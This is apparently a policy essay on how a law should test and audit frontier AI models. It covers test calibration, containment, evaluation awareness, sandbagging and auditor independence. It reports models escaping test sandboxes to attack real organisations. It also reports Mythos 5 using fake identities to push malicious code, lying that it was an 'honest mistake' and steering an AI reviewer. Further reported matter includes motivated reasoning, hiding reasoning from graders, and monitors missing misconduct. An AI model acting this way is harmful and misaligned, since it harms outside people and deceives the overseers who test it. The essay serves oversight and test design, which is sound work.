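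Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Timing three experts on each of 40 tasks that take a working week would require 4,800 hours of skilled labour, which would cost METR $720,000 at $150 an hour. Tasks that call for judgement are harder still, because software can't score them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So people still have to write the tests and mark some of them.

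The trend in these figures seems more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 20 hours might therefore be as short as 9 hours or as long as 46.

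The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law shouldn't use a time horizon as its pass mark, but it can use the trend in time horizons to decide how often to replace the tasks.

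A legislature might write today's hardest tasks into a statute that takes effect in 18 months. If the trend continues, the horizon will double five times by then, from 27 hours to more than five months of full-time work, and the test will no longer distinguish one leading model from another.

This failure is at least on the safe side, because a model that solves every task fails the capability test. But if every new model fails it, the outcome depends entirely on the attacks on safeguards, and the legislature should make sure that the money and expertise go to those attacks. The law could retire a set of tasks after a year, or as soon as any model solves half of them, and pay for a replacement in advance. Otherwise the regulator may need new tasks when nobody has a year to write them.

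### Keeping the model inside the test

A model capable enough to need a hacking test may also be capable of doing damage during the test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems during such tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers Meta's, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covers Google's.

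Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, and their instructions didn't limit where they could look for the hidden information they had to retrieve. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, the model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. In the third, the model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

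Anthropic at first described these events as closer to operational failures than model failures. In September, after a longer study, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by discounting evidence that the systems were real and being willing to do harm to finish a task. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, but the same models might do something similar elsewhere.

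The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which happened in January but was not found until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

Containment therefore needs its own specification. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers that a drafter could largely copy:

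- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the testers check this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- The testers confirm that each task has a solution, because a model stuck on an impossible one may look for a way around it. Impossible tasks were also part of the Hugging Face break-in.
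- The instructions name the permitted targets and actions. They say "you should not access the internet" and not "you do not have internet access", since the second may turn out to be false.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

The monitor shouldn't rely on the model's reasoning alone. Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the old transcripts. Those that reviewed reasoning after the fact would have missed the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

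I would add three rules. The model needs a way to give up, since the January incident followed a failed attempt to abort the task. The testers should keep an index of every run and its network settings, so nobody has to search hundreds of millions of transcripts later. The law should make one named party responsible for the environment, because both Anthropic and its partner assumed it was configured as intended.

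Real criminals have internet access, so a test without it may understate what they could achieve. Copying public manuals, software libraries and hacking tools into the environment solves most of this problem while still keeping the model away from published answers. Some tests need a live connection, and Anthropic will agree to those case by case if it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the test's limits. That caution is justified because the UK AI Security Institute's separate incident happened in a test that deliberately included internet access.

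A law also has to allow for interruptions in testing. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests after the incidents and resumed them only with the new rules in place. When testing is interrupted, the release should wait until the tests are finished. If a statute let a developer release a model because testing was late, a developer could avoid the test after a containment failure.

### A test plan for the cyberattack clause

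The plan below puts these choices together. It assumes $150 an hour for specialists and $60 for volunteers.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment check | Two security engineers supervise the model as it tries to escape from the replica | 1 week | $12,000 |
| Elicitation | Four engineers improve the model's tools, using 100 practice tasks | 4 weeks | $216,000, including computing |
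| Flaw-finding test | The model, without safeguards, gets 50 attempts at each of 300 secret tasks | 2 weeks | $900,000 |
| Red teaming | Four specialists look for help with other stages of the attack | Same 2 weeks | $48,000 |
| Trial with people | Ten teams of four use the model on 30 tasks it failed alone | 1 week | $96,000 |
| Attack on safeguards | Sixty teams of four try to get useful help from the finished product | 1 week, if needed | $576,000 |

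A task counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts succeeds, because the criminals need only one working flaw. The elicitation team works for at least 20 business days and continues until another week adds fewer than three solved practice tasks. After the main test, AI reviewers screen all transcripts, and people read every apparent success and a random sample of 300 failures. If more than 5% of the sampled failures come from bugs or refusals, the testers fix the cause and repeat the affected tasks.

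The red team tests the assumption behind the 19% threshold, that the model helps the criminals only with finding a flaw. If the red team finds that the model also helps them turn the flaw into a working attack or stay unnoticed, the threshold must be lowered.

The trial tests the other main assumption, that the model alone does about as well as people using it. Suppose the model solves 26 tasks, the most it can solve and still pass. If the teams then solve three of the 30 tasks they try, the combined success rate is about 18%, just under the threshold. If they solve four, it is about 21%, and the developer must treat the model as over the threshold. With so few tasks, this is a rough check, but it would expose a large error.

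Each of the 400 tasks also needs a flaw that experts have confirmed and nobody has published. At 30 hours of expert work per task, writing them costs $1.8 million. Five developers could split this at $360,000 each, provided that none of them sees the tasks. Some real equipment has no flaw that anyone can find, so guaranteeing one in every task makes the test somewhat easier than real work. The test may therefore overstate a model's ability, which is safer than understating it.

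The plan costs about $1.6 million per developer, or $2.2 million if the safeguards need testing. That is between 1% and 2% of the $140 million that a training run at the American compute threshold might cost. The eight or nine weeks the plan takes may bother developers more than the money. They can shorten the wait by starting elicitation on an unfinished version of the model, which would leave about four or five weeks of testing after training ends.

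## When the model recognises the test

The test plan for the cyberattack clause assumes that the model does its best on the 300 tasks. A test for unprompted attacks assumes that a model that leaves other people's systems alone during the test will also do so in a customer's network. Both assumptions are weaker if the model can tell it is being tested.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Deliberate underperformance*, also called sandbagging, means doing worse on purpose. A model may recognise a test and still do its best, so awareness alone doesn't invalidate a result. But the tester then needs evidence about whether it changed the result. For a test of conduct,

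measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

where a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and r₂ is how often it misbehaves in the rest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs it takes for real and never in the others. If it recognises 43% of the runs, the test shows a rate of 1.1%, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 95%, the test shows 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of 20.

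In a test of ability, a model that could solve 60 of the 300 tasks would need to fail only 34 on purpose to pass. Giving the model 50 attempts at each task doesn't prevent this, because it can hold back every time.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. If it believes it is in a simulation, it may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) therefore measures "simulation awareness" separately from a model's suspicion that someone is testing its conduct.

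### How often models notice

The table gives recent figures. The first three rows come from simulated hacking exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. The last row comes from the system card Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

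| What counts as awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning raises the possibility of a test of its conduct | Mythos 5: 2% |
| Asked afterwards, the model says the exercise was at least partly such a test | Mythos 5: 45% |
| The model's written reasoning states that the replies to its commands are fake | GPT-6 Astra: 89%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 24%; others: under 10% |
| Readings of the model's internals link awareness to a choice it makes | Mythos 5.2: 43%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

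The first two rows describe the same model in the same exercises, yet the figures differ by a factor of more than 20. Mythos 5 may have recognised many tests without writing that down, or the question may have prompted it to guess. The two figures are not enough to tell which.

Written reasoning leaves things out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the automatic grader but wrote none of this in its notes. A model can also mention being tested more often for reasons unrelated to awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card, Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and different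 phrasing. Readings of the model's internal activity suggested awareness in about 29% of transcripts.

The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is hard to interpret. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores 6 or higher, where the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to something it does. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction. A model that became more careful and one that became more reckless could get the same score.

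A model's statement that it is in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such statements in the company's real internal traffic. At 100,000 tasks a day, that would be 760 mistakes a day.

### The attack on a real developer

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that models took against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

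The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. They had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, but Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again, disguised as a fix. The maintainer never approved it, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real harm. The institute noticed only because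 its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

One model also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later models found and used the accounts it had left behind, so the 122 runs were not independent trials.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic found that the model repeatedly guessed at the test computer's password in six of the eight less serious runs and tried to steer an AI code reviewer in five. Anthropic's tone changed as it learned more. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted the company on the need for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely. By October, it was calling the model's conduct "a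 severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

### What changed when the model knew the target was real

Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", which suggested the fairly innocent explanation that it believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the worst run.

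A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet connection was live. The model continued from this edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI model made up realistic replies to its commands, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

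With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still prepared or made an attack in all 25 replays, which implies with 95% confidence that it would do so at least 89% of the time. Adding a section that told it not to attack had a much larger effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Developers would normally put such an order in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

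Because the clarifications changed what the model said but not what it did, a mistaken belief poorly explains the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. The researchers found no equally bad arguments for the maintainer being real.

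As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more confident that the maintainer was simulated, although in 18 of 25 runs an AI reviewer judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. The diagnosis is tentative because it relies on the model's own statements and the researchers had no details of its training.

The lesson for a drafter is that asking a model about ethics can be nearly useless as a test of its conduct. Mythos 5 would have given the right answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked after summaries that led them, when asked, to say that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

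### Better behaviour or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
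| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Each of the two zeros has a different caveat. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to succeed, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

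Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Even allowing for the unfinished runs, this general rating seems to have hidden a large difference in one dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's models show a similar problem. In OpenAI's own test, described earlier, Sol often attacked the surrounding security infrastructure and Astra never did. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol. The two tests measure different behaviours. Astra also usually said that the replies to its commands were fake, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack outsiders on the real internet.

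Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. The newer models did suspect much more often than Mythos 5 that their conduct was being tested.

Suppose training had changed nothing, so that Mythos 5.1 still attacked in 60% of the runs it didn't recognise as tests and in none of the others. It would have to recognise about 99.5% of the runs to produce the measured rate of 0.3%. That is possible, since a model can recognise a test without saying so, but it seems unlikely. Training probably accounts for some of the improvement, though nobody can yet say how much.

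### What testers can do about it

The obvious response is to make the test more realistic. UK AISI found that a more realistic set-up reduced how often three earlier Anthropic models considered that they were being tested. But strong models are getting harder to fool. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. The most realistic environment is the real internet, and the July incident shows why testers can't simply use it.

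Testers can instead vary the framing and see whether behaviour changes, as in the replays. This gives direct evidence about cause, but it takes many runs. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate of misbehaviour from a 10% rate, testers need about 430 independent runs of each version. If behaviour does not change, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may have taken both versions for tests.

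Inspecting a model's internals can reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't write this down, as the figures for Mythos Preview suggest. The readings are hard to check, however, and may fail on unfamiliar cases, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did.

The best evidence of how a model behaves in real use comes from observing it there. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review, with about a dozen sets of tests, before staff could use it as an agent. According to *Section 4a*, from the same online summary of the system card, the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. But by then the model can do real damage. A period of restricted, monitored use inside the company is a reasonable compromise, provided that the monitors don't accept the model's own account of what is real.

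The easiest response is to give good results less weight. UK AISI did this when Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research, saying that it couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested had affected the results. A drafter can quantify the reduction. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate after 300 clean runs is 1%. If the model recognised the test in 43% of them, only 171 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 1.8%.

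Even this discount may be too small. Mythos Preview's output clearly showed awareness of being tested mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in ones designed to look like tests. If internal awareness follows the same pattern, the runs left after the discount are the mild ones, which provide the least evidence about severe misconduct.

When a model recognises the test, evaluators shouldn't discount bad results as much as good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models have said the same thing while attacking real people.

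### What a law can require today

Testers can already measure awareness and disclose it, so a legal specification can require them to. For the cyberattack clause, the requirements might be:

- For every test of conduct, the developer reports how often the model mentioned a test, how often it identified one when asked afterwards, and what internal readings showed if it has them. It states how it defined and scored each.
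- It reports misbehaviour separately for runs with and without signs of awareness.
- It runs at least one important test under two framings and publishes the difference, with a margin of error.
- The auditor checks for deliberate underperformance on the flaw-finding tasks. If there is good evidence of it, the score doesn't count, and the developer must treat the model as over the threshold.

The last duty needs a way to tell a serious check from a token one. The developer could train ten copies of the model to hold back in different ways and mix them with ten ordinary copies, without telling the auditor which are which. An auditor who finds eight of the ten has a method that works fairly well on planted cases, although with so few copies its true detection rate could be between 44% and 97%.

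A method that detects planted cases of a model holding back may miss cases that arose by themselves in training. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is holding back, and the method never raises a false alarm. A clean result reduces that chance to about 1% if the method catches 80% of real cases, but only to about 3.6% if it catches 30%. Nobody knows which detection rate is right, or whether 5% is a reasonable starting estimate.

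A law therefore can't yet demand proof that a model is concealing nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues only that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that such capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, so an outside auditor probably can't promise more. Even the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose is aimed at deception by the company, which leaves open the possibility that an honest company is wrong about its own model.

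If a statute demanded proof anyway, developers would have to stop releasing models or sign a statement they couldn't support. A drafter can ask for a narrower statement an auditor could check: which methods the developer used to look for concealed ability, how many planted cases those methods caught, and what they found in the model itself.

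## Who may carry out the audit

Under the cyberattack clause, someone must keep the 300 tasks secret, run them, and report how many the model solved. The difference between 26 and 27 can hold up a release, so the developer has a strong interest in who does the counting. Current proposals include four kinds of auditor: an outsider whom the developer picks and pays, a private verifier with a government licence, government testers working from their own offices, and government evaluators stationed inside the company.

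### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider hired by the developer | Weak, because the developer can replace it | Can start within weeks | Whatever the developer chooses to buy | Developer sets the terms |
| Licensed IVO | Better, because the licence is at stake, but the developer still picks and pays | Slow to begin, since licensing comes first | A regulator checks it | Developer sets the terms, within limits |
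| Government testers | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Depends on staffing | Can use secret intelligence about attackers | Cleared staff, but secrets leave the company |
| Embedded government evaluators | As above, and they may grow close to their hosts | Fast once in place | Learn the company's systems well | Secrets can stay in the building |

The first arrangement, private hiring, is the quickest because it has few rules. The companies in the White House accord gave themselves 28 days to hire an external auditor, and no licensing system could work that fast. Private hiring also gives a developer access to small specialist groups, which employ many of the best testers.

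Government testers don't depend on the developer's fees, and they may know things that no private firm does. That knowledge matters a great deal when the test concerns attacks by a foreign intelligence service whose methods are classified, but little when it concerns a small group of criminals with ordinary hacking tools. But a government may want to exploit the security flaws that a model finds during a test, so the law should say whether testers must report them to the manufacturers.

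According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant, and normally moves them after seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. AI evaluators might need to move sooner, because they would work beside engineers earning several times as much and might hope to join them. Banning evaluators from working for the company for two years afterwards would help, but it would also put off some good applicants.

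Embedding evaluators at the company works best for models that only staff use, because the evaluators can see a model before anyone outside knows it exists. It is less useful for a test that takes 50 attempts at each of 300 tasks, which needs computing power and a team more than it needs someone on site. Using both embedded evaluators and an outside testing team is probably better than using either alone.

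### How a verifier would get a licence

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House gives the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant's plan must cover the benchmarks and methods described earlier. It must also explain which subcontractors the applicant would use, what technical qualifications its people have, and how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer made them.

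To grant a licence, the Under Secretary has to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. An Under Secretary who took the second requirement literally would license nobody, because no one can yet ensure that a model isn't hiding an ability.

That would also prevent the assessments from starting. A very large developer has a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the rules take 180 days and the first licence another six months, developers could wait until two years after enactment to hire one. The bill could fix this by setting a date after which government testers do the work if no IVO is available.

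Independence is hard to define, and the bill leaves most of the definition to regulations. These must cover an IVO's funding sources and revenue and require it to audit its staff and leadership for ties to the industry. Many people who know how to test frontier models used to work for the companies that build them. Excluding anyone who had worked for one in the past five years would remove many of the best candidates, but ignoring past jobs would let people assess safeguards they had designed. As a compromise, it seems reasonable to bar people from assessing a former employer for two years after they leave, but let them assess its competitors.

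The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on any of six grounds:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence.
- Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer failed to act on adequate advice.
- Advances in technology make its methods obsolete.
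- It fails to meet its other obligations.

Under the fourth ground, an IVO that missed a hidden ability would lose its licence even if it had used the best available methods, because the exception protects only an IVO that found the problem. The fifth ground could apply often, since hacking tests now become too easy for leading models within months.

The threat of revocation may be weak. If one IVO serves three of the roughly five very large developers, revoking its licence would leave all three looking for a replacement at the same time. Financial regulators have had this problem since 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal and left only four large firms to audit most big companies. The July bill's section on verification sets fines for developers' violations but none for IVOs. A fine or a temporary ban on new clients would be easier to use than revocation.

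Lawsuits wouldn't discipline IVOs much either. A licensed IVO is immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Even then, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly passed a dangerous model and the resulting blackout cost $10 billion but hurt nobody, the utilities couldn't sue it. Some protection makes sense, because a non-profit with a few dozen staff could never insure against a $10 billion claim. But the immunity should not cover deliberate misconduct, whatever the damage.

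The bill has two useful checks on the verifiers. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and asked for further improvements.

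Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill keeps the IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws. Representative Obernolte, who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one, though he and Trahan are still talking. The change on state law matters to auditors because the July version would have displaced Illinois's audit requirement. If both laws applied, one company might need an auditor that met Illinois's requirements and an IVO that met federal ones. The two governments could make compliance easier by recognising each other's qualifications.

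### Who pays

Under the July bill, a large developer can't hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The bill applies these two bans only to compliance auditors. It leaves conflicts of interest for IVOs to the regulations, even though IVOs make the harder and more valuable judgement. Congress should write both bans into the law for IVOs too.

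The bans leave in place the auditor's largest incentive, which is to win the next contract. Suppose an audit earns its auditor $1 million of profit a year and the developer might renew it for five more years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 60% would cost the auditor about $2.5 million in expected profit, even with no contingent fee.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other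 people recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's ability. Even so, the experiment's method would suit the cyberattack clause. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their AI spending, and the regulator could assign each of them a licensed auditor for three years. A second auditor would rerun 30 of the 300 tasks, chosen at random, for about $90,000 in computing. A developer might fairly object to an auditor with close ties to a competitor, so each developer could veto one assigned auditor.

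Anthropic's circulated draft, by contrast, lets laboratories pay their evaluators, who need no licence and can certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could also never set standards for evaluators. Purser replies that a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

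Developers would hire and pay their auditors under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft nobody could remove a bad evaluator. A reasonable objection to licensing is that it gives politicians power over who may audit a company they dislike. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious" administration and attributes the draft partly to that experience. But a licensing body with some protection from political control is a better answer to this worry than an unlicensed market.

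### Four accounting firms and a social network

Since 2023, Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditors check whether each platform or search engine meets the Act's duties, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children.

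The DSA's conflict rules are stricter than those in the FRONTIER Act. The DSA bans contingent fees, and an auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. The four big accounting firms did most of the auditing. EY audited Google and Meta, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. The exceptions included the consultancy FTI, which audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm that audited Wikipedia.

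For each duty, an auditor concludes that the platform's compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails on a single reporting duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails on twenty. Comparing platforms therefore requires reading the individual conclusions, which depend partly on the auditor. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. That is legally understandable, but those were often the duties the public most needed to know about.

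The bigger weakness was the criterion for measures against systemic risk, which the Act requires to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Under the Commission's audit rules, each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor builds its criteria from them. An accountant can easily check whether a platform has published a contact address, but has much less basis for judging whether its measures protect elections.

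Researchers had predicted some of this. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the law passed, that auditors with only a few very large clients could become captured by them. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann argue that traditional audit firms may reduce ambitious technical methods to standard procedures, or weaken them through subcontracts and tight timetables. Keller worries in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits give platforms a reason to prefer rules that auditors can check by counting over rules that need judgement.

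A law can have good conflict-of-interest rules and still produce uninformative audits. The FRONTIER Act runs this risk because its test of "acceptable" mitigation is about as vague as "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It also allows subcontracting, which could let an accounting firm hold the licence while a small group of hackers does the difficult work. However, the bill keeps the licensed firm fully responsible and holds subcontractors to the same conflict and qualification rules. A drafter could also require the people who ran the tests to sign the technical findings.

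### Too few people, and standards for something else

A few private organisations, including METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, have done much of the published outside testing of frontier models. Most of them specialise, as SecureBio does in biological risk and Irregular does in hacking.

A full system would need roughly 70 specialists, judging by the test plan for the cyberattack clause. In that plan, containment, elicitation and red teaming take 26 person-weeks per model. If each of the other three risks in the EU Code took about as much work, and five developers each released four major models a year, the tests would occupy about 45 people full-time. Writing a new set of 400 tasks for each risk every year would occupy another 26. Seventy is a small number for a profession, but these specialists would be hard to recruit because the developers want to hire the same people.

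Money alone won't solve this quickly, because new auditors would have no agreed method to learn. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methodologies and deliverables that don't yet exist. It would make more sense to start with one or two risks that testers already know how to examine, such as cyber offence, and add others as methods improve.

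Existing accreditation standards cover related work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The requirements cover the competence of these bodies' auditors, but a company can be certified without anyone testing what its models can do. The standard is therefore much better suited to a compliance audit than to the 300 tasks.

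ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Its impartiality rules are useful, especially the ban on certifiers designing the product or advising on it. But certifiers need a standard to certify against, and none exists for dangerous abilities in frontier models. An organisation could also meet every requirement of 17065 without knowing how to draw out a model's hacking skill.

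Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It covers the circumstances of a test more than the tester's skill, and members cannot lose a licence for ignoring it.

None of these documents measures whether an auditor is good at finding dangers. A regulator could test this with the planted models described earlier. It could give each applicant ten models, some with a hidden hacking ability, and license only applicants who identified most of the models with that ability. The exam would need new models every year, but it would be a better test of an auditor's skill than a list of degrees.

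### Pressure on government testers

Developers don't pay government testers, but the government can still put pressure on them. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the federal testing centre, now renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre.

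In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

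Neither report shows that anyone has changed a result. An informal reporting line is still a bad arrangement for an auditor, because it leaves no record of who asked for what. Outsiders also have difficulty checking it because the centre has stopped publishing its reports. Congress began asking why in August. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. One director left within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

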